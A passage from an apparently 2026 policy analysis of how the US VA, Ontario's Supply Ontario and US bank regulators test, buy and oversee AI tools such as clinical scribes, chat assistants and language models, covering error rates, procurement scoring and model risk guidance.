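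VA had no way to measure how much clinical work staff did with the chat tools. The best evidence comes from an application that two employees built for sharing prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical, of which 56 were for writing notes, 17 for summarizing and 6 for other purposes. The prompts show that staff had adapted the chat tools to do the scribe's job, but because people chose which prompts to share, the counts don't measure what share of all use was clinical.

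VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized that users were responsible for how they used them. One leader said the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions". The inspectors called the comparison to search engines flawed, because a search engine finds links to websites, while these tools generate new text from their sources, such as an entry in a patient's record. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web.

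The argument about responsibility is stronger, since clinicians should check a note whichever tool drafted it. But they should check the scribe's notes too, and VA still tested the scribe. Individual users also can't easily spot patterns. If a popular prompt caused the tool to leave out an allergy in one note in 50, some clinicians might miss the mistake, and each one who caught it might think it was a rare slip.

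VA OIG cites a study of AI-drafted clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. If left uncorrected, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. These rates may not apply to VA, because the wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model makes mistakes. VA did not centrally evaluate its staff's prompts or the resulting output.

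VA also could not identify notes that staff had written with AI, so if it discovered that a prompt was faulty, it could not find the affected patients. The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, and staff may report what happened to a patient without knowing that AI played a part. The AI leaders had also not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools. The inspectors had considered the matter urgent enough to issue an early warning in January (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

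A VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance in M-25-21 was to minimize bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which fairly describes much of the memorandum. The inspectors replied, also correctly, that it requires precautions in proportion to the risk. The inspectors had the better argument in this case, because VA had already classified drafting clinical notes as high-impact when the scribe did it.

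The inspectors recommended that VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and include AI in its patient safety programs. VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full. It promised guidance on performance assessments before deployment, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use. The target date is April 2027, 15 months after the inspectors' first warning, and the plan doesn't suspend clinical use in the meantime.

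The inspectors had used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other evidence. They judged that this use was not high-impact because the AI's output was not a principal basis for their decisions. They used prompts that had already been evaluated and peer reviewed, and they checked the output against the sources. The same product can therefore reasonably be labeled high-impact for one job and not for another, and a use without that label can still have safeguards.

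### Approving a tool for no particular job

An agency can check a chat tool's security once for all its staff, but it must know what they will use the tool for to check whether it is accurate enough. The scribe has one job, so VA could ask what would happen if it did that job badly. It was easy to treat the chat tools as harmless because they had no stated job.

M-25-21 applies the "high-impact" label to uses, not products. It also counts a significant change of purpose as a modification that may require a new assessment. An agency that followed the memo strictly would assess note-writing with VA GPT as a separate use. But nobody formally proposes a use like that. A clinician writes a prompt, colleagues copy it, and staff end up using the tool for a new task that nobody has added to the inventory.

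This is likely to be a common problem. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) reports that OMB created a separate reporting category for widely used commercial tools so that agencies could focus individual entries on specialized and high-impact uses. The category saves paperwork but could also hide high-impact uses of ordinary tools. Both uses that the Department of Energy relabeled in April were general Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may fit most of what the laboratory's staff do with them, but it can't fit every possible use.

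Sharing models between agencies creates a similar difficulty. Under both M-25-21 and the new DHS directive, agencies are to share their custom-developed models. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Wilkinson's article that one part of DHS could adopt a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. He was concerned about privacy and civil rights, but a model's accuracy can also change with the job.

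VA could not test every prompt its staff might write. To support a claim that each of the 56 shared note-writing prompts makes a serious error in under 1% of notes, it would need experts to check at least 299 notes per prompt, or 16,744 in all, and find no serious errors. If it approved three standard prompts instead, they would need to check at least 897. VA could then tell staff not to put drafts from any other prompt into a patient's record until it had tested that prompt.

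## How do public buyers compare competing products?

Public buyers normally compare competing products by giving each one points on several criteria and adding them up. The choice therefore depends on how well they test the products and how many points the test is worth. Ontario and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) each had competing AI scribes write notes from the same recorded visits, then had people judge the notes. Accuracy made up only 4% of Ontario's score, and the province approved 20 vendors even though its evaluators had found errors in the notes from all of them.

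### Two recordings for each vendor

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved AI scribes that clinics could buy from if they wished. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency drew up the list. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to a scored stage, in which Supply Ontario sent them all the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. The vendors ran the recordings through their own products and returned the notes. Medical professionals from Ontario Health and from OntarioMD, a company owned by the province's medical association, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

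| Error | Vendors, of the 20 approved |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Hallucinated | 9 |

Some of the hallucinations were referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Others were findings, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. A doctor who read that note later might see no reason to check for a lump.

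Omissions were the most common kind of error, but the audit's summary chart makes them look like the rarest because its "incomplete information" category counts only the six vendors that missed details in both recordings.

The counts don't show how often scribes make mistakes in ordinary use. All the vendors worked from the same two conversations, so most of the 12 wrong drugs could have come from one drug name that was hard to make out. Two recordings are also far too few to judge any one product. No clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings, so nobody knows how many would also have missed the mental health details.

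Supply Ontario could have run a larger test. Slides in the Alliance for Healthier Communities' *Sustainable Implementation of AI Scribes in Ontario* (2025) show that OntarioMD had judged the accuracy of 152 scribe notes in an earlier study. The slides list mental health visits, physical examinations, multiple speakers and languages other than English or French among the challenges. Supply Ontario could have made a recording to test each of these.

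Supply Ontario also didn't watch the products write the notes. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If a product wrote a good note half the time, its vendor would have a 97% chance of getting at least one good note in five attempts. The auditors did not report that any vendor had done this, and it can't have helped much if any did, since all 20 submitted notes with errors.

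### How Supply Ontario shared out the points

The scored stage had 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 (70%) to join the list. The last two columns show the approved vendors' average results.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 23% | 83 | 69% |
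| Controls on bias | 10 | 2% | 6 | 60% |
| Security controls, apart from the next two rows | 63 | 12% | 45 | 71% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 | 30% |
| Independent audit of security (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 4% | 7 | 35% |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 | 91% |
| Business matters, such as price, training and ease of use | 28 | 5% | 23 | 82% |
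| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 | 60% |

Points for presence in Ontario depended on things like ownership, local partnerships and where the company had its headquarters. A vendor with no such presence would lose 159 points and could join the list only with a perfect score on everything else.

Vendors needed 371 points overall, but no single criterion had a minimum score. A vendor could get zero for accuracy, bias and all the security criteria and still reach 407 points with perfect scores on the rest, slightly more than the approved vendors' average of 405.

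Supply Ontario defended its weights by saying that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave enough emphasis to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. A mandatory requirement can be stronger than any number of points, because a vendor that fails it is excluded. But vendors met these requirements by declaring that they did, so the requirement for comprehensive notes could exclude only a vendor that admitted its notes weren't comprehensive. Of the vendors that passed this stage, 17 then left important details out of their notes.

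The weight Supply Ontario gave to local presence is easier to defend as industrial policy than as a way to choose a scribe. A province may reasonably want to support its own companies, and a local vendor may be quicker to help a clinic when something breaks. Supply Ontario could have served both aims by using local presence to choose among products that were already accurate and secure enough.

### What Supply Ontario took on trust

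The evaluators also relied on vendors' statements about security. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 supplied no independent audit report or security certification, and five supplied no threat and privacy assessments. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, which describes the arrangement to potential buyers, says vendors had to provide at least one recognized certification, but the auditors found that vendors could instead give a date by which they would have the documents. Evaluators also accepted vendors' word that they kept patients' data in Canada.

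Vendors had to describe their procedures for handling bias but did not have to show results, such as whether the scribe made more mistakes with some accents than with others.

In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, argue that this reliance on vendors was a more important finding than the hallucinations. They are probably right about security, because a doctor can compare a note with what the patient said but can't check where a company stores the recording. The failure on accuracy was different, because Supply Ontario collected its own evidence but gave it little influence on the result.

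Ontario's government had the same trouble with an identity-checking service that uses facial recognition rather than a language model. In its own 2022 report, the vendor described its test group of 214 people as "too small". A 2023 test of whether the service could detect impostors covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The responsible ministry did not challenge either report, so asking vendors for test results isn't enough unless someone reads them critically.

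### How a less accurate scribe can win

Imagine two vendors that differ only in local presence and accuracy. On everything else, both get the average score of the approved vendors.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario (159 points) | 150 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the notes (20 points) | 4 | 20 |
| Everything else (351 points) | 257 | 257 |
| Total (530 points) | 411 | 377 |

If Vendor A's notes are poor and Vendor B's are perfect, both vendors would join Ontario's list. A buyer choosing only one product would pick Vendor A by 34 points, because its 50 extra points for being local exceed the most Vendor B can gain from accuracy.

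If the buyer required at least 12 of the 20 accuracy points, Vendor A would be disqualified and Vendor B would win. Vendor B would also overtake Vendor A if the buyer made accuracy worth more than 62.5 points, or about 11% of the new total.

A minimum accuracy score keeps inaccurate products out, but it doesn't help an accurate product that loses too many points on other criteria. If Vendor B had only 90 points for local presence, its total would be 367 and Ontario would reject it despite its perfect notes, with or without the minimum. Giving accuracy more weight could get Vendor B onto the list, but without a minimum, a vendor with poor notes could still make up the lost points on other criteria. A buyer that cares about accuracy therefore needs both a minimum score and more weight on accuracy, at least when other criteria carry as many points as they did in Ontario.

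A minimum score is also less useful when the test is unreliable. If the buyer tests each scribe on two recordings and rejects any that makes a serious error, a scribe that makes such errors in 30% of visits would still pass 49% of the time.

### When Ontario tested the products

Critics said the audit described old technology. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated. The article also wrongly dates the province's recommendation of the 20 scribes to 2024. The purchase was still under way when OntarioMD presented its slides on January 22, 2025, and the partners planned to publish the list by March. The arrangement took effect on April 27, 2025, so the vendors must have submitted their notes before then, probably during the preceding winter.

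The test was therefore a little over a year old when the audit came out, and Falk is probably right that newer scribes do better. But vendors change their products long before the approval expires. Ontario's arrangement runs until April 2028, with an option for one more year. Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply in January 2026 but excluded those already on the list, so the exercise produced no new evidence on the original products. A clinic that buys one of them in 2027 may get a newer version than the one tested, and although that version may well be better, the approval doesn't show that it is.

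Falk also argued that every serious user of scribes expects clinicians to review the notes. In Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, an Ontario minister replied that the errors had come up in testing, not in use with doctors. This is weak reassurance, because tests are meant to find errors before doctors use a product, and the province approved the products anyway. OntarioMD told doctors to check the notes, but the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm they had done so. A buyer can't assume that review will catch the kinds of errors found in testing.

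Falk's better argument was that without an approved list, clinicians would turn to consumer tools that nobody had examined. In September 2024, before the list existed, an Ontario hospital had a privacy breach when a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. An imperfect list may be better than none, but that doesn't mean the list had to include products that made serious errors in a two-recording test, especially since Ontario could have approved fewer than 20 products.

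### What Supply Ontario agreed to change

The Auditor General of Ontario made five recommendations about AI scribes and future purchases. Supply Ontario rejected half of one and accepted the rest, sometimes in weaker terms.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy | Disagreed |
| Set minimum scores for those criteria | Agreed, with emphasis on security and privacy |
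| Adopt good practice from elsewhere, and have scribes make users confirm that they reviewed each note | Agreed; will study whether mandatory confirmation is feasible |
| Get independent security reports every year, require them in bids and check what they contain | Agreed; yearly reports are in current contracts, and it will consider requiring them in bids where feasible |
| Require results of bias tests, or run its own | Agreed; will require results from vendors |
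| Require live demonstrations | Agreed; will "consider" them |

The promised minimum scores could fix much of the problem in the two-vendor example, but only if one of them is for accuracy. Supply Ontario's reply mentions security and privacy controls but not accuracy. The yearly reports are also about security, so they won't show whether a scribe has started to confuse two drugs.

Supply Ontario could carry out all of the recommendations and still judge each scribe on two conversations, because none of them requires a larger test. Live demonstrations would only make it harder for vendors to select their best notes.

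The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a June meeting, describes how Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organization, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a year's license for a scribe. The program drew partly on Ontario's work. An outside advisory group set the clinical, privacy and security requirements, helped test the vendors and watched live demonstrations. The provinces could then share one evaluation, which makes a larger test more affordable.

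About 90% of clinicians in an independent evaluation of the program considered the scribe valuable. That is good evidence that clinicians wanted the product, but it doesn't measure how accurate the notes were.

### The VA compares scribes with clinicians

A study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the VA, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, included the human baseline that Ontario's test lacked. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written each one.

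The visits covered acute low back pain, chest pain, a new diagnosis of diabetes, a consultation with a pharmacist and a nurse's follow-up with a heart failure patient. Trained actors played the patients. According to Federal Practitioner, two of the recordings had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had speech through a medical mask. The VA therefore tested the products on accented speech, whereas Ontario had only asked vendors how they dealt with accents.

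The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, which gives up to 50 points across ten aspects of a note. Among these are accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organization, internal consistency and freedom from hallucination. The clinicians' notes scored higher on average in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) and Federal Practitioner give these averages:

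| Case | Clinicians | AI scribes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |

The scribes also did worse on all ten aspects when the researchers combined the cases, with the largest gaps in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. The gaps were wider in visits with noise or masks. A buyer that tested only clear recordings would therefore overestimate how good the notes would be in a noisy clinic.

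The gap between scribes and clinicians ranged from under 6 points to over 23 across the five cases, and this variation matters as much as the overall result. A buyer that tested only the heart failure visit might have decided that scribes were nearly as good as clinicians, while one that tested only the back pain visit might have rejected them all. Five cases are better than Ontario's two, but with this much variation they still can't give a reliable average for primary care.

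The scores also don't show how many dangerous mistakes the scribes made, since good organization could offset a wrong drug in a note's score. Ontario's evaluators reported specific errors but had no human-written notes for comparison. A buyer would learn more by combining the methods. Clinicians would write some of the notes, and evaluators would count the serious errors in all of them and use a quality score for everything else.

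### What the comparison leaves out

The clinicians in the study probably had an advantage over clinicians at work, because they wrote from recordings without the usual pressure to finish before the next patient arrives. Notes written in a clinic at the end of a long day might score lower. However, the researchers noted that they had not included professional human scribes, who might have scored higher than the clinicians.

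Taylor Anderson, a specialist in clinical computing at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that the study also didn't cover the usual practice, in which a clinician edits the scribe's draft. The findings therefore apply to unedited drafts, and the edited note that ends up in a patient's record could be better than either the scribe's draft or a note the clinician writes unaided.

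The products were probably old as well. They had entered the VA's AI Tech Sprint, a competition that began in 2023. ExecutiveGov (2024) listed its 15 finalists for clinical dictation in March 2024, and the VA had chosen winners by that July. If the researchers tested the versions entered in the competition, the results were almost two years out of date when they were published.

The published results don't identify the products, which is their biggest limitation for a buyer. The researchers said "contractual limitations" prevented them from interpreting results for specific vendors. An average across 11 scribes helps a hospital decide whether to trust scribes in general, but doesn't show which one to buy. The best of the 11 might have matched the clinicians in some cases while the worst pulled the average down.

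Ontario's audit has the same gap, since it reports how many vendors made each kind of error but doesn't name the vendors. A doctor who uses an approved scribe can't tell from the audit whether it was one of the 12 that recorded the wrong drug. Public money paid for both tests, and other hospitals and clinics could have used the results. A public buyer could avoid this gap by telling vendors, before they enter, that it will publish results by product.

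### How the VA used its results

The competition led directly to contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs had told companies beforehand that winners might receive sole-source contracts, awarded without further competition, for pilots in live VA settings, according to its notice about the planned purchase. FedScoop's *VA plans to award AI tech sprint winners contracts* names the intended suppliers as Abridge and Microsoft-owned Nuance. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reports that Knowtex, another finalist, later replaced Nuance. Abridge's contract was reportedly worth $5.3 million.

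It isn't clear how much the note scores influenced these choices. The VA called the competition rigorous, but the published study doesn't name the vendors, so outsiders can't check whether Abridge and Knowtex produced the best notes or won on other grounds, such as price or security. The VA may have had good reasons for its choice that don't appear in the study.

The VA continued testing after the competition. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a three-day trial at the department's simulation center in February 2025. Sixteen specialists in cardiology, gastroenterology, neurology, and cancer and blood diseases held simulated visits while two unnamed scribe products recorded them at the same time. Some visits included a translator, a family member or noisy interruptions. Because both products recorded the same conversations, differences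 between their notes could not come from differences between visits. This design suits the last stage of a purchase, when few enough products remain for specialists to test each one.

The VA then ran a pilot at about ten medical centers in late 2025. In 2026 it is working to extend scribes to every facility, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026). That expansion had begun by the time Reddy and colleagues' study appeared. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the researchers called for independent, vendor-neutral assessments before large-scale use. The VA had already done much of this by running such an assessment itself. Other health systems can't benefit from the assessment in the same way until they know which product earned which score.

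### What purchasing rules require

OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion to M-25-21, sets general rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. It directs agencies to test proposed products as far as practicable before choosing one, so that they understand what each can and can't do. Contracts should let the agency keep monitoring and evaluating the product after purchase, and should require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features or components.

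M-25-22 comes much closer to what a buyer needs than Ontario's process did, but it doesn't specify how many cases to test, how much weight to give accuracy or what minimum score to require. An agency could test each product on two recordings, give the results 4% of the points and argue that it had complied. M-25-21 requires testing for high-impact uses, which in practice means using cases like the agency's own, but for other uses a vendor's prepared examples might be enough.

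The rule requiring notice of new features is also ambiguous. It plainly covers a new button that summarizes a patient's history, but may not cover a new language model behind an existing button. An agency that wants notice of model changes should require it in the contract, and specify that these include changes to the model's instructions.

A later memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals specifically with language models. It requires contracts to hold vendors to two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes being factually accurate and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not favoring political positions. Agencies must ask vendors for documents that show how a product meets these principles, such as an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's capabilities and limits, and guidance for users.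 Agencies must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles.

M-26-04 therefore relies mostly on what vendors say about their products. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's evaluations, but they don't have to run their own. Vendor documents are useful for learning how the company built and adjusted the model, which a buyer can't easily discover by testing. They are much less useful for judging whether the model is fit for a specific job. For example, a summary of a model's general limits won't show whether the model will correctly answer a question about how long unspent benefits stay on a card in Missouri.

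England has more specific guidance for AI scribes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England told health organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements meant to show that their systems are accurate. Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance without an outside check. Registration makes a company legally answerable for that declaration in a way that Ontario's approved list did not, but it doesn't replace testing in the buyer's own clinics.

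### Contract terms that keep a test useful

The agency that wants an assistant for benefit claimants could start from M-25-22 and add more specific terms. It would keep several hundred of its own test questions secret from vendors. The contract would let the agency run these questions at any time, including after the purchase, and publish results that name the product.

The vendor would have to give, say, 30 days' notice before changing the model and let the agency try the new version during that time. If the new version scored below the minimum, the agency could keep the old one or end the contract without paying a penalty.

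Vendors have reasonable objections to such terms. Keeping old versions running for individual customers costs money. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not control when that company withdraws it, and waiting 30 days to fix a security flaw would put claimants at risk. The agency could allow urgent fixes immediately if the vendor reports them the same day and the agency can suspend the assistant while it reruns its questions. It could also accept a replacement when the old model is no longer available, if it keeps the right to refuse one that fails.

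Small buyers, such as a county office or a family practice, may not have the staff to test competing products or the bargaining power to set terms for a large software company. A state or national program can negotiate those terms once for everyone, and it could also share the cost of a larger set of test cases. Each office would then need only a short additional test on whatever is specific to its own work, such as local rules or the languages its clients speak.

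## How do banks validate models, and do they apply this to language models?

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold and which payments to investigate. Errors can be expensive, so banks list, validate, approve and monitor their models through a formal practice called model risk management. This practice comes closer than impact assessments or purchasing scores to showing whether a model is fit for a specific job, because validators compare the model's predictions with what later happened. But US guidance on the practice has excluded language models since April 2026, and this comparison works poorly for them anyway.

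### Validating a credit-default model

The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It sets out principles and leaves the procedure to each bank. Suppose a bank applies these principles to a model that estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within a year. The figures in this example are invented.

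The bank first adds the model to its inventory, a list of the models it uses or is developing. The developers write down the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance of default within 12 months on personal loans of up to $20,000. They use this statement to choose data and tests.

The bank then judges the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions rest on the model's output. The bank can often measure this, in this case by the $2 billion it has lent in personal loans. Purpose is a matter of judgment. A model that helps the bank control its financial risks is more material than one that picks which customers get a leaflet. The loan default model is high on both, so it gets a full validation. If a model is low on both, the bank might only list it, monitor its performance and occasionally check that it hasn't become more material.

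Validators next examine conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design and data make sense for its purpose. They might notice that the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the model has learned nothing directly about applicants the bank refused. If the bank plans to approve more applicants like them, good results on past borrowers may not carry over.

The developers will already have tested the model on data it has not seen. In out-of-sample testing, they hold back some loans while building the model and see how well it predicts their outcomes. In out-of-time testing, they use loans from a different period, usually a later one. The second test is often harder to pass because interest rates, wages and the bank's marketing may have changed between the two periods.

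Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the bank made 15,000 loans a year ago.

| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 200 | 212 |
| 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 231 |

The model ranked the three groups correctly, and its estimates for the first two were close. In the riskiest group, 81 more people defaulted than it predicted. If borrowers default independently, random variation in a group that size would typically be about 11 defaults, so chance is a poor explanation. A downturn that hit many borrowers at once might explain the gap. A bank that only needs to rank applicants could tolerate this error, but a bank that sets interest rates from the estimates would charge its riskiest borrowers too little.

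People other than the developers must be able to question all of this, a process bankers call "effective challenge". Under SR 26-2, these reviewers need enough expertise to criticize the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. In this case, they might approve the model only for applicants whose estimated chance of default is below 10%, and have staff decide on the rest until the developers fix the problem.

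The bank then monitors the model for as long as it uses it, since customers, products and the economy change. It sets its own limits for acceptable performance. The bank normally validates a model before first using it, but if it needs the model urgently, it can use it before validation, provided it tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring.

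### A sound model can be wrong for another use

Under SR 26-2, an accurate and well-built model can still be high-risk if the bank misapplies it. Suppose another team starts using the default model to price five-year loans. An applicant with a 2% chance of default in the first year has about a 9.6% chance over five years if the risk stays the same every year. But people's circumstances change, and nobody has tested whether it does. The model's validation gives little support for this new use, even though the model is as good as before at its original job. The bank should analyze the new use and check whether its existing controls still suit it.

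This principle is very close to the idea of fitness for a job. A bank that followed it would treat drafting letters and summarizing loan files as separate uses, even if the same product did both.

SR 26-2 also asks banks to consider the risk from all their models together. If several uses depend on one supplier's language model, a single fault could affect them all at once, and validating each use separately might not reveal this.

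### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US regulators were advising on credit-scoring models by 1997. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many institutions relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a severe downturn. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* partly blames the lack of independent challenge for the losses that followed. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC issued SR 11-7, the guidance that shaped model validation for the next 15 years, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

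SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management, on April 17, 2026. A briefing from the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), compares the two.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Included methods based on mathematical theories | Only complex methods, based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
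| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigor of the review matters more than where validators sit |
| Testing methods | Detailed advice on back-testing, checking code and studying overrides | Brief principles |

The law firm Davis Polk notes that bank examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. But regulators now say they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or operates in an unsafe or unsound way.

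A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images, including language models) and agentic AI because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without the footnote, the guidance might not have covered a system that drafts letters, because it defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates".

Under the same footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine its controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. The bank must therefore still decide how to control a language model, but the footnote doesn't require validation or name any particular check. The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, including a neural network that predicts defaults.

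Banks may find this boundary hard to apply. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to the model that predicts defaults. Only the second model is covered, but its risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, so a careful validator would have to check the language model too. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with agents, which often contain traditional models.

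### What regulators have added since

In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, the regulators promised to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA still described this request for information as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Five federal agencies had already asked about banks' use of AI and their controls over it in March 2021, according to regreport.info's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021).

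On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI. The framework has 16 components, including permitted use, testing, monitoring and suppliers. Its central idea is that controls should depend on how much harm a failure could do, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

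According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management may be useful, but a bank may need to adapt how often, how widely and how independently it validates a system. The reasons include the harm an error could do, how quickly the system changes, whether the same input can produce different outputs, and how much the bank relies on models that other companies keep updating.

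These are sensible adaptations, but the framework imposes no duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably still read it closely, since it shows what an examiner may ask about. The Federal Reserve and FDIC have not joined the framework.

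The Treasury Department also issued an AI risk management framework for financial services in February, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

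Examiners are also asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become a topic in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These are reasonable questions about security and control, but a bank could answer them all well without knowing how often its language model makes errors in letters to customers.

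### A language model that drafts replies to complaints

Suppose a bank wants a language model to draft replies to customers who complain about account fees. An employee will read and edit each draft before sending it. SR 26-2 doesn't cover this system, but the bank could still try to follow the same steps as for the default model.

A bank can easily extend its model inventory to language models. The entry for a model used on fee complaints would cover that use only and record the model's version, its instructions, the fee policies it can search and the employee responsible.

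A statement of purpose may be even more useful for a language model than for the default model, because a language model will respond to almost any request. Morrison Foerster suggests that a bank might document what a system is not designed to do, what data it may use, what actions it may take and when a person must step in. Here, the bank could state that the model may explain a fee and propose a refund but may not promise one. It could also require that complaints that mention discrimination or fraud go straight to a specialist.

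Materiality is harder to judge. If the bank gets 50,000 fee complaints a year and the average fee is $35, only $1.75 million is at stake, compared with $2 billion in loans. The bigger problem is whose losses count. SR 26-2 defines model risk as possible "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are losses and bad decisions at the bank. But if the model wrongly tells a customer that a fee is not refundable, the bank keeps $35 it should have returned, which looks like a small gain unless someone notices the error.

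CRA points out that the 2011 guidance also counted damage to a bank's reputation, and recommends that banks keep weighing non-financial consequences. The OCC's November framework helps with this because it suggests classifying systems partly by their effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse a mistake.

The bank can only partly check the language model's conceptual soundness. Validators of the default model can ask why it uses each input and where the data came from. But the supplier of a language model usually doesn't disclose detailed information about its training data, and nobody can yet fully explain why the model produces one sentence rather than another. SR 26-2 describes a milder form of this problem for models bought from suppliers, but still advises banks to understand a supplier's design, development data and performance. CRA considers this difficult for small banks,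 which have little influence over large suppliers.

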